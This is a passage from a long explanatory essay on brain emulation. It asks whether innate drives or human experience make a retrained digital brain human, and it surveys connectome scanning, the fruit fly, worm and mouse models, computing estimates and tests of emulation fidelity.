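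In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be two hundred years after a destructive upload as about themselves today, a result that baffled the survey's author. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would, by definition, still be enthusiastic, while an emulated sceptic would be dismayed to find out what they were running on.

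## Whether innate design or human experience makes a mind human

The retrained network may still have a human mind even if it isn't the person whose brain was scanned. A newborn baby has nobody's memories, yet we expect it to grow up thinking and feeling like a human. Some people attribute this to innate design, meaning the drives, reactions and ways of learning that everyone inherits. Others attribute it to experience, which for everyone so far has meant a life among other people.

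Human inheritance and human upbringing rarely occur separately, because anyone with a human brain has also had some kind of human upbringing. An engineer who retrains a digital brain can keep the inheritance and change the upbringing, or the reverse. The alien that grew up in a human family had a human upbringing without human inheritance, but its joking and sulking as the family did was an assumption of the story. The two sides disagree about whether such an alien would really behave that way.

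### Which parts start with nothing useful

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, has a detailed hypothesis about what people inherit. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, he says a part of the brain *learns from scratch* if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A deep neural network with random weights and a blank flash drive both start this way.

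Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch, and calls this part the learning subsystem. The cortex, which is the brain's folded outer sheet, and the striatum, which lies beneath it and helps select actions, make up about 80% of the brain. The cerebellum adds about 10%. Byrnes calls the rest of the brain the steering subsystem. It is mostly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which work from birth to keep the body running, supply drives such as hunger, and produce reactions such as flinching.

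Genes still provide the cortex's learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age, so the cortex isn't a blank slate. Byrnes says his hypothesis would still hold even if each of 50,000 patches of cortex had a different learning algorithm. The steering subsystem also has considerable abilities of its own. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

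If Byrnes is right, the engineer could fairly simply erase what a person learned but keep what they inherited, by randomising the weights in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and leaving the hypothalamus and brainstem alone. Apart from the adult wiring, the result would be close to what a baby starts with.

The steering subsystem also stores a few things from experience, so the boundary isn't completely sharp. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Another circuit, in rats, increases the appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. If people have similar circuits, the retrained network might keep a craving that the original brain acquired but have no memory of how it began.

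### Newborns and random wiring

If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must produce whatever useful things a newborn does. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex has no control over a baby's eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. That supports his hypothesis as it applies to movement, but is weaker evidence about whether the cortex already makes some sense of what the baby sees.

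Evidence from babies is also hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out theirs. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, so any ability it shows may be learned rather than innate.

Byrnes also believes that every area of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, although adults use different areas for seeing, speaking and planning. If the areas are so alike, inherited circuitry can't easily explain why they end up doing such different things. A single learning algorithm could explain it if each area receives different input, just as engineers train one type of network to produce text, images or music. The premise is disputed, though. Areas of the cortex vary in their layers, the shapes of their cells and how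 they develop, and Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of the same algorithm.

Byrnes's most interesting argument is that some neurons have to learn their weights because their inputs seem to be wired at random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many ways before passing them on. Byrnes thinks that, within each small neighbourhood, chance decides which cell receives which signals. If so, evolution could not have given the next neurons in line suitable weights in advance, because their inputs mean something different in every individual.

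This would explain why evolution gave these areas no head start, even though one would be useful. But it applies only where the wiring is random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in how the corresponding cells connect, but Byrnes is extrapolating when he says the same of vertebrates. He says he is confident mainly because the hypothesis has helped him explain many other facts about the brain, which is a reason to take it seriously but is difficult for anyone else to check. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis, because they think evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules.

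### Lessons before birth

A commenter discussing the hypothesis with Byrnes points to animals whose eyelids experimenters kept closed from before they could see. Neurons in the animals' visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles and are arranged in orderly maps. The cortex therefore seems to contain something useful before it has any visual experience.

Byrnes asks whether the same is true of animals that never had retinal waves. These waves are bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. He suggests that the cortex may learn from them as if they were real images. The commenter replies that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice whose waves are poorly coordinated also fail to follow moving stripes.

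This reply supports Byrnes's view more than it undermines it. If the cortex needs the waves to organise itself, it seems to be learning from them, but the animal's genes make its retina produce them. Innate design can therefore provide some of the training data as well as the learner. An engineer who randomised the cortex and began retraining with a simulated birth would leave out this earlier training, and might need to simulate the waves too.

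The commenter also questions whether a brain ever has a starting point, because its cells are still moving into place and forming connections while activity is already changing them. Later research makes a starting point even harder to identify. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, describes studies in which new types of brain cell kept forming well into an animal's youth, especially around the time its eyes opened. One of the studies also linked sensory experience to how areas of the cortex become specialised, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases*.

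If experience helps determine the cell types, which the engineer keeps, the retrained network retains some effects of the original person's childhood. These might be effects that nearly all childhoods produce, such as a cortex ready to process vision. In that case, they would make the network more human without making it more like the original person.

### How a few drives could shape a whole mind

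Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that neuroscientists should describe the brain by its architecture, learning rules and initial state. He is much less interested in the complicated circuits the brain learns. He doesn't need to know, for example, how the cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

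Marblestone is talking here about how to understand brains, not what makes a mind human. A network could be easy to describe by its architecture even if everything human about it came from training. He also suspects that much of evolution's work went into reward functions rather than architecture. Reward functions are the built-in rules that make some outcomes good or bad for the learner. He writes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that a learning machine can learn almost anything, and that the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn.

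Genes cannot refer to things that a person will discover only later, but Marblestone uses Byrnes's theory to explain how inherited reactions could become attached to them. Suppose something small and dark scuttles towards a girl. A simple visual circuit outside her cortex detects it, and she flinches. Part of her amygdala, a structure involved in fear, then learns to predict the flinch from whatever her cortex was representing just beforehand. As her cortex learns about spiders, and later the word "spider", her amygdala learns to predict the flinch from these too. Eventually she flinches when someone tells her there is a spider on her back. She inherited the detector, the flinch and the ability to learn the prediction, but not the word or the concept.

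Marblestone thinks shame may work the same way. He imagines his embarrassment if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's ideas badly on the podcast. People don't inherit a fear of embarrassing themselves on podcasts, but if they are born able to recognise some crude signs of status and disapproval, their brains can learn what predicts those signs in the society they grow up in.

A behaviour can be both learned and innate in origin. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It tries different sounds until it produces a song that its brainstem rates highly, and so learns the song of its species. On this view, randomising the weights in the cortex wouldn't stop the retrained network from being human, because human drives and learning rules would guide the new weights towards a human mind.

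Some indirect evidence suggests that evolution put more detailed design into the steering subsystem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review that had not yet passed peer review, reports that the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. The Scientist's *A Cell-by-Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain* reports that researchers had expected the rest of the mouse brain to resemble the cortex and were surprised by how different it was. Marblestone argues that inherited circuits need many cell types so that each neuron can recognise its proper partners, while a learning system can repeat a few types. But the hypothalamus also controls many hormones, which might require a variety of cells even if it had few inherited reactions.

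The theory as a whole is speculative, as Marblestone says. It implies that a mind could be intelligent without being very human. According to Marblestone, Byrnes thinks a system needs far less built-in steering to be intelligent than to have human-like social instincts and ethics. Marblestone adds that language models learn language without anything like a baby's social drives.

### What fits in a genome

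The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which requires two bits, so the genome contains about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes in the interview, which is what one gets by using a whole byte for each base pair.)

Describing the synapses would take far more information than the genome contains. For a cautious estimate, assume that a brain has 100 trillion synapses instead of 170 trillion, and that each weight takes four bits, enough to distinguish sixteen strengths. The weights then contain 400 trillion bits, about 67,000 times as many as the genome. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes a little over 36 bits, so recording where each synapse leads would take about 3.6 quadrillion bits, roughly 600,000 times as many as the genome.

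Much of the genome also serves purposes other than building a brain. Marblestone points out that people have a lot in common genetically with yeast, because much of the genome is needed just to make a working cell.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argued in 2019 that many animals inherit much of their behaviour through compact rules for growing a brain. A rule that makes each cell of one type excite its nearest neighbours of another type could set billions of weights at once. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea by greatly compressing the weights of artificial networks. Before any further training, some of the networks rebuilt from the compressed weights performed almost as well as fully trained ones.

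The genome therefore cannot list the weights of the cortex one by one, but this does not mean that those weights start out random. Zador and Byrnes can both accept this arithmetic. Byrnes objects that Zador's 2019 paper treats the brain as a single whole, without considering that the cortex might depend on learning much more than the brainstem does.

Drives need much less space than weights. Patel suggests thinking of the reward functions as about a thousand lines of code. At eighty characters a line and eight bits a character, that comes to 640,000 bits, or about 0.01% of the genome. The estimate is very rough, because a line such as "laugh when a friend is teasing you" relies on other circuits that recognise friends and teasing.

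Nearly all the information that the engineer erases must have come from experience, or from chance events as the brain grew. Most of that information distinguishes one person's brain from another's, and both people have human minds, so its origin doesn't show that experience makes a mind human. Whatever makes a mind human must be something that people share. It could be in the genes, or it could come from experiences that nearly everyone has, such as being cared for, hearing a language and living in a body that gets tired.

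### Learning from human data

Jacob Cannell and Quintin Pope, who write about machine learning and AI risk, think what a system learns from matters a great deal. Cannell holds that intelligence comes from a general learning algorithm with enough computing power, and that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain rather than a collection of special mechanisms. On that view, the algorithm is not what makes a mind human, because other primates have much the same one.

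Cannell compares training language models to distillation, in which engineers train one network to reproduce another's outputs without seeing its weights. People wrote most of the text on the internet, and it reflects what they thought. He argues that a model that learns to predict this text is therefore partly distilling human minds. He says this let him predict that language models would share human biases and weaknesses. The examples he gave in 2023 included susceptibility to flattery and priming, and the ability to write poems while struggling to multiply.

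Critics reply that copying human errors doesn't require human thinking. A table of schoolchildren's answers to multiplication questions would contain their common mistakes, such as that seven times eight is 54, even though the table does no multiplication. Predicting what people think is one way to predict what they write, but there may be others. Early chatbots also had some inhuman quirks, such as bizarre reactions to certain meaningless strings of letters. One critic compared a language model to a realistic painted statue, which looks human until someone scratches the paint.

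The table is too simple to settle the matter, since it contains answers only to questions the children were asked. If a model makes human-like mistakes in unfamiliar situations, it has probably learned something about how people arrive at their answers, though it may use quite different steps. The original brain and a program that merely simulates it, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, could likewise make the same mistakes for different reasons.

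A bigger problem with the example is that human text comes from people with human drives, who wrote about hunger, jealousy and homesickness because they felt them. A model that learns from their writing is indirectly shaped by innate human design, even though its own design is not human. Language models may therefore show that a system can pick up human patterns of thought without human drives, but not that those patterns would exist if nobody had the drives.

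Pope points out that engineers can train nearly the same architecture to process text or images. Most of the difference between the resulting models comes from their data. He also believes that AI researchers and evolution have arrived at similar learning methods, which consist mostly of prediction, with some learning from reward. If so, similar data should produce broadly similar minds. Researchers can test this by comparing separately trained networks.

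But Pope thinks innate circuits matter as well as data. He explains our liking for ice cream by saying that people inherit circuits that reward them for eating sugar and fat. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond and make the person more likely to seek it out again. A child with different circuits could eat the same ice cream and learn to avoid it.

Pope also compares the genome to the code that trains an artificial network, and the brain's connections to the network's weights. By this analogy, the engineer in the second thought experiment reruns the same training code from a new starting point. Whether the result is human then depends on both the code and the data, and Pope doesn't say which matters more.

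### How much can minds vary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks possible minds vary enormously and that all human minds occupy a tiny part of the range. He compares people to cars of the same make and model with different paint. An artificial mind could fall anywhere in the range, and he sees little reason to expect it to resemble ours.

Pope objects that we can learn very little from the size of the sphere. An ant walking on a crumpled piece of paper in a large room can reach far fewer places than a fly in the same room. Similarly, training may lead only to a small, oddly shaped set of the minds possible in principle. Pope cites an experiment in which a training method limited changes in a network's roughly 30 million adjustable numbers to 40 directions or fewer. He accepts that ordinary training is much less restricted, but still expects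 it to reach only a tiny part of the space.

That answers only the argument based on size, because the set of minds that training can produce might be small and still be very unlike ours. Pope argues that the set includes human-like minds because the data comes from humans and artificial learning is similar to the brain's.

Yudkowsky's argument is about AI designed without copying a brain, so it applies less directly to the retrained network, which starts with a human architecture. If people resemble one another because they have the same engine, a network that keeps the engine should resemble them too. The comparison with cars therefore supports the side that emphasises innate design, provided the engine includes the drives and randomising the weights leaves it intact.

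### Four ways to retrain the network

Byrnes, Cannell, Pope and Yudkowsky don't discuss this exact procedure, so the answers below follow from simplified versions of the two views. The drives stay intact unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Retraining | If innate design matters most | If experience matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood with a body | Human-like | Human-like |
| The same childhood, with random drives | Perhaps intelligent, but with inhuman wants | Largely human-like |
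| Text alone | Human drives with little to attach to | Human-like in thought and speech |
| An inhuman environment | Human in its drives and reactions | Not human-like |

**A human childhood with a body.** This version has both human drives and a human upbringing, so both sides should expect a human-like mind, and success wouldn't show which side is right. Failure would be more informative, because something other than the drives and the upbringing would have to be responsible. For example, the engineer might have left out the retinal waves, or the adult wiring might not suit a beginner.

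**The same childhood, with random drives.** Suppose the engineer also randomises the hypothalamus and brainstem, then adds a separate controller to keep the simulated body breathing. The network might find warmth unpleasant, show no interest in faces and get a strong reward from turning left. Someone who emphasises innate design would expect it to develop very strange wants, if it learned much at all. Its cortex might still learn to predict what people say and do, so it could understand jokes without finding them funny.

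Someone who emphasises experience could reply that the network would learn human concerns from its family, much as a language model learns them from text. But it wouldn't really have the same childhood. Marblestone says that children spend the first couple of years of life largely getting to the point where they can make eye contact and communicate through language. A network that never looked at its carers would miss most of what they were trying to teach it. If it turned out badly, the cause could be its random drives, its unusual experience, or both.

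The engineer could separate these causes by giving the network a recording of everything an ordinary child saw, heard and felt, so that it received human experience whether or not it was interested. The network could learn a great deal by predicting what came next, but it would find it hard to learn to *want* what the child wanted, because its own reward circuits would respond to different things. The case for innate design seems stronger here, and Pope's explanation of ice cream supports it.

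**Text alone.** Cannell's argument suggests that text could give the network recognisably human ways of thinking, since human minds produced it. But the network might not be able to read enough of it. At 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, a network running in real time would read about 1.75 billion words in twenty years. That is less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the network would have to learn much more efficiently than GPT-3 did.

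On Byrnes's theory, it would also miss the events that connect drives to ideas. It could read thousands of stories about spiders, but nothing would ever scuttle towards it and make it flinch, so its amygdala would never learn to predict a flinch. If it later wrote a moving account of grief, someone who emphasised experience might take this as a sign of a human-like mind, while someone who emphasised innate design could say that it had learned how bereaved people write. The disagreement is similar to the one about copying human errors, except that this network has circuits that might have produced real distress if its childhood had been different.

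Suppose the network grows up in a simulated bat's body, finds its way by echoes and never meets a person. If experience matters most, it should develop a mind suited to flying in the dark, with no human concerns. If innate design matters most, it should still have human hunger and fear, and perhaps a wish for company that it can't satisfy. But it would have nobody to feel ashamed in front of, for example, so even on this view many of its human traits might remain only potential.

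The engineer could later give it a human body and introduce it to a family. If it soon started looking at faces and seeking company, that would be good evidence that some human wants don't require a human upbringing. If it treated voices as another kind of echo, the result would be harder to interpret. Its drives might never have been enough, or it might have met people too late, after a period in which the brain needs certain experiences to develop normally. Studies of severely deprived children face a similar problem.

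## How much of a brain a scan can capture

The arguments about the scanned copy all depend on an accurate scan. Chalmers's principle applies only if the copy has the original's fine-grained organisation, and Parfit's view only if it has the original's memories. A poor scan might produce somebody else, a mind with damage that no human brain has ever had, or something that doesn't work at all. How good the scan has to be depends on what the brain uses to store a person. Neuroscientists haven't settled that, but some are trying to find out by modelling much smaller brains.

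### Reading the structure and making it run

The first task is to work out the brain's structure from images of thin slices. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex with roughly 16,000 neurons. People have fully checked the software tracings of 104 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in mouse cortex, a person needs about 40 hours to check the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of large cell. If each of the 16 billion neurons in a human cortex took as long, checking them would take about 320 million person-years. The developers of a new AI system called PATHFINDER claim it makes checking 84 times faster, which would reduce the total to just under four million person-years.

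The images would also fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, before compression. These are problems of cost more than of principle. Preserved tissue doesn't change over time, so a scan can take as long as needed.

The second task is to turn this structure into model neurons that respond as the real ones did. In a small living animal, researchers can record the neurons, then adjust the unknown numbers in the model until its activity matches the recordings. They can't do this for a whole human brain. Even in mice, brain tissue scatters so much light that microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Researchers would instead have to study smaller brains and tissue samples to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply that rule to the human scan.

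There is some evidence that a synapse's strength can be estimated from its structure. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. A detailed scan may therefore contain enough information to estimate the brain's weights at least roughly.

If a scan didn't capture the strengths of a brain's synapses, digitising the brain would start to resemble randomising its weights and retraining it, because an engineer would have to guess the strengths and adjust them until the model behaved like the original.

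### What the wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopy reveals little about ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. If two neurons have the same shape and inputs but different channels, one can fire steadily and the other in bursts. The images also often don't show gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between neurons.

Some chemical signals don't follow the wiring. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can change how whole groups of neurons respond, and short proteins called neuropeptides can have similar effects over seconds or hours. Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters in the worm *C. elegans* by activating individual neurons in its head with light and watching how the others reacted, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also affected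 cells they had no synapse with.

A connectome also leaves out most of what glia do. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and among other things they help control the chemicals around synapses. Nor does a connectome record which genes are active in each cell, though the brain has to make new proteins to store lasting memories. Inherited differences between people can matter too. One common variant of the COMT gene, which researchers have linked to better working memory, affects how quickly the front of the brain breaks down dopamine.

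Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which of these details an emulation needs. The answer depends partly on whether a detail is particular to the person. If all neurons of one type have the same ion channels, the engineer only needs to identify a neuron's type and can look up its channels in a database. But if neurons adjust their own channels as a person learns, the scan has to measure the channels in every cell.

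Better microscopy could provide some of the missing information. In expansion microscopy, technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes the synapses large enough to study under a light microscope. They can then attach coloured labels to particular proteins, and have done so for about twenty kinds in one sample. Nobody has yet labelled the proteins at every synapse in a mammal's brain this way.

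### Memory in a silent brain

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation. They first cool the patient, often to below 20 °C, in a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. The brain's measurable electrical activity stops and can remain absent for about half an hour while they operate. Some patients suffer strokes or other complications, but most wake up knowing who they are and remembering their lives.

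Long-term memories must therefore be stored in some structure that lasts when neurons stop firing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to scan a dead brain. However, the cold also preserves the proteins and much of the chemistry inside each cell, so the operation doesn't show that this structure is the connectome.

In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores memories and whether a preserved brain could be emulated. About 70% agreed with the usual account, that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its pattern of connections and the strengths of its synapses. But respondents didn't agree on which physical details were critical, and the median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that a preserved brain contains enough structure for a successful emulation.

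### A fly's brain as a working model

In October 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Checking it took about 33 person-years. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned most of it, about 127,400 neurons, into a working computer model.

Each neuron in the model is a simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which slowly leaks back to a resting level and resets whenever the neuron fires. The weight of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is

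*w*(*i*, *j*) = *W* × *s*(*i*) × *n*(*i*, *j*),

where *n* is the number of synapses between them and *s* is +1 if neuron *i* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The team inferred *s* from the chemical that each neuron probably releases. *W* is a single number for the entire brain, and the only one they had to fit. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar sensors fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends its mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum rate.

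The model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. It has no gap junctions, its dopamine and serotonin act as ordinary excitatory signals, and its synapses never change.

Even so, the model did well in tests of feeding and of grooming the antennae. The team activated its taste or touch neurons, noted which others responded, and switched some of those off to see whether the response depended on them. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments in which they had activated or silenced the same neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, about 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. One new prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding.

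This is impressive for a model with one fitted number. It suggests that for some reflexes, the number of synapses and whether they excite or inhibit matter more than most of the missing details. But feeding and grooming circuits are probably similar in every fly, and the team could compare the model only with other flies because the scanned fly was dead. The results are therefore evidence for what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation. They don't establish whether the model has the habits of the particular fly it came from, and even genetically identical flies differ in lasting ways, such as a preference for turning left or right.

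The equation also shows that wiring and weights can be hard to separate. The model calculates a connection's strength from its number of synapses, so a complete record of the wiring also contains most of the information about the weights.

### Putting the fly in a body

Shiu's model had no body. In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where he works, connected it to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. In the company's video the fly walks, cleans itself and feeds.

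The connectome produced only part of this behaviour. Simulated sensations activated neurons in the brain model, and the activity of a few output neurons determined whether the fly walked, turned, groomed or fed. Separate controllers then calculated its leg movements. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, does much of this, but the FlyWire brain map doesn't include it. Critics objected to people calling the result an uploaded fly.

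Lifelike movement is weak evidence for a brain model. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network to imitate recordings of real flies, and their virtual fly walked, flew and made sharp turns without a connectome. A better test of the Eon fly would be to scramble the connections in its brain model and see which behaviours disappear, since any that remained would come from the controllers.

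*The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a later hobbyist program that puts a fly's nervous system into the video game. It uses a newer connectome, from a male fly, that includes the nerve cord. The programmer left out connections with fewer than five synapses and gave the neurons the same simple rules as Shiu's. The compressed wiring takes up about 23 megabytes, as much as a few photographs. The map is now trivial to copy, but it still doesn't include the fly's ion channels, neuromodulators or learning.

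A human copy would need a body too, because a brain without any sensation or movement might not keep working normally for long. Whether that body would have to match the original is less clear, and Zanichelli and colleagues set out both sides. People's skills are adapted to the length of their limbs and the pull of their muscles, and some of that adaptation is in the spinal cord, which a brain scan would miss. Hormones from the rest of the body also affect mood and drives. On the other hand, people lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through electronic implants without becoming somebody else.

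A rough simulation of the body would probably be enough for the copy to remember its life and recognise its friends. The copy might play the piano badly at first, but if it could still learn, it could adjust much as people do after an injury. It might also feel strange if its simulated glands were wrong, and correcting that would require a better simulation of the glands.

### Worms, fish and mice

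The worm *C. elegans* is the standard example of how little researchers can do with a wiring map alone. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, got a simulated worm to crawl, but for years its nervous system received no sensory feedback from its body. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes that feedback. Its 136 model neurons steer a virtual body in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its developers fitted the properties of the synapses to recordings from real worms because the wiring map didn't include them.

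One reason for the slow progress is that the 1986 map combined parts of several worms. Individual worms are less alike than researchers once assumed, and as many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections may differ between two worms of the same age. Recordings are also scarce. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on data from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They extrapolate that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

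Some of the difficulties with the worm may not apply to people, because the worm relies unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses and many of its neurons don't fire spikes. But larger brains also use neuromodulators, so the worm is still a reason to expect that a human connectome would be incomplete in the same way.

A young zebrafish may soon provide a better test of whether a model can match the brain it was built from. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same brain to map its connectome. With both datasets, they could build a model from the wiring and compare its activity with the activity recorded in that fish. In their September 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome to be finished about a year later.

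In mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It has around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have fully checked only about 2% of the neurons. A separate model from the Allen Institute covers about 230,000 neurons of the same region. Its builders inferred many of the connections from statistics and adjusted their weights until the model fired like a real mouse's cortex. A later comparison found that the model still produced the wrong electrical currents, and researchers had to change the weights and add feedback connections.

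That episode illustrates what neuroscientists call degeneracy, where different settings of a circuit can produce the same behaviour. A model may therefore match the recordings it was fitted to and still work differently inside from the real circuit. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, such a model would be a simulation, not an emulation, and it might go wrong when conditions changed.

Forecasts of when brains will be emulated vary. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that the brains of a fly and a zebrafish could be fully emulated in three to eight years, and a human brain in a few decades. The median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey expected a worm brain to be emulated around 2045 and a human brain around 2125. The people who build brain models are much more optimistic than their colleagues. They know the tools better, but they also need funding for them and may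 have a lower standard for what counts as an emulation.

### Running a human brain in real time

The computing power needed to run a human brain in real time depends enormously on the level of detail. The table gives some of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates. The last column compares them with El Capitan, a supercomputer in California that reached about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second in a standard test in 2025.

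| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | El Capitan's time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 10^18 | 10^4 | 0.6 seconds |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10^4 | 1.5 hours |
| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10^25 | 10^6 | 64 days |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 10^14 | 180 million billion years |

These times assume that the computer has enough memory, but El Capitan has only about half of what the first row requires. Updating 170 trillion synapses a thousand times a second means 1.7 × 10^17 updates per second, and each update takes several operations, which explains the first row's figure.

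More recent estimates for the middle levels are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The range covers models that treat the neuron as a single point and models that divide it into five compartments, each with its own voltage. If human neurons need the same, simulating 86 billion of them would take at most about 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second and 2.6 petabytes, which El Capitan could supply. However, a detailed neuron model can have thousands of compartments, so the requirements could be much higher if five are not enough.

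Memory and communication between chips now limit brain emulation more than raw speed does. A single advanced chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain in real time, but it can't hold the one to two terabytes that the model requires. If the model is split between many chips, they have to exchange spikes constantly, and the connections between them become the bottleneck. The Allen Institute suggests that a human emulation might take an entire data centre.

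Present hardware could therefore run a simplified network the size of a human brain, and researchers have already run some that approach that size. Those networks aren't copies of anyone's brain, because nobody has the data needed to make one. If a faithful copy had to simulate individual molecules, no foreseeable computer could run it at any useful speed.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that enthusiasts for emulation underestimate what a connectome leaves out. Much of emulation's appeal is that copying the brain's parts and their connections would reproduce the mind without anyone having to understand it. Mandelbaum replies that this works only if no detail finer than the connectome affects the mind, and many do. For example, a drug can put someone to sleep, calm them or make them hallucinate, probably without altering any connections.

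That argument refutes the view that the connectome alone is enough, but it is less clearly an obstacle to copying a person. A sedative changes someone's state, but their memories are still there when it wears off. The copy would certainly need some realistic chemistry, or it might be permanently sedated or manic. It would not necessarily need a record of the exact amount of serotonin at every synapse on the day of the scan.

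Mandelbaum expects functionalists to retreat to a finer level and calls the resulting position "subneural functionalism". He thinks it saves functionalism but makes emulation impractical, since a finer level means more to measure, store and understand. This would be true if the relevant level were molecules, but it could be finer than the connectome and still much coarser than a map of every molecule. Recording how sensitive each of 86 billion neurons is to each of fifty chemicals would take 4.3 trillion numbers, about a fortieth of the number of synapses. Measuring them all would be very hard, but storing them would take little extra space.

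The other option, in his view, is a biological theory of consciousness, much like Searle's. He thinks it remains a serious candidate but doesn't claim it is true. One argument for it, from Ned Block, uses an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can name only three or four of the letters. But if a signal picks out any one of the rows just after the letters vanish, they can name three or four from that row. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve but could report only a few, so being conscious of something can't be the same as being able to report it.

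If Block is right about what people see, this counts against global workspace theory. It doesn't show that biology matters, because a copy with the same fine-grained organisation would take in and lose the letters in the same way and, by Chalmers's principle, would have the same unreported experience.

Mandelbaum's most unusual worry is that an unconscious upload might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires. If beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action, it might have no beliefs either, and be only a large computer that nobody knew how to use.

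But a copy could lack motivation in two ways. If the scan missed the dopamine system, the copy might sit still, as some people with severe Parkinson's disease do, and everyone would notice the fault. If the scan was accurate and the copy lacked only conscious experience, then like the unfeeling robot in Chalmers's argument, it would still get up, ask for coffee and complain about its work. One could still deny that it *wanted* the coffee it asked for.

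### Testing a copy against its original

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a battery of tests for checking whether a scan has worked. They define fidelity as how closely the copy's characteristics match the original's, and they assume that emulation will be possible.

Some of the tests compare how often the network's neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes and how closely their firing is synchronised. These tests can reveal faults in the computing as well as the scan. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too long, its neurons begin to fire together when real ones wouldn't. Halving the length of the steps reduces the problem but doubles the computation, so an engineer has to decide how much accuracy justifies the extra work. The same trade-off applies to the number of compartments and the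 effort spent on finding missed synapses. Linssen and Koene point out that synapses the scan fails to detect could appear as amnesia in the copy.

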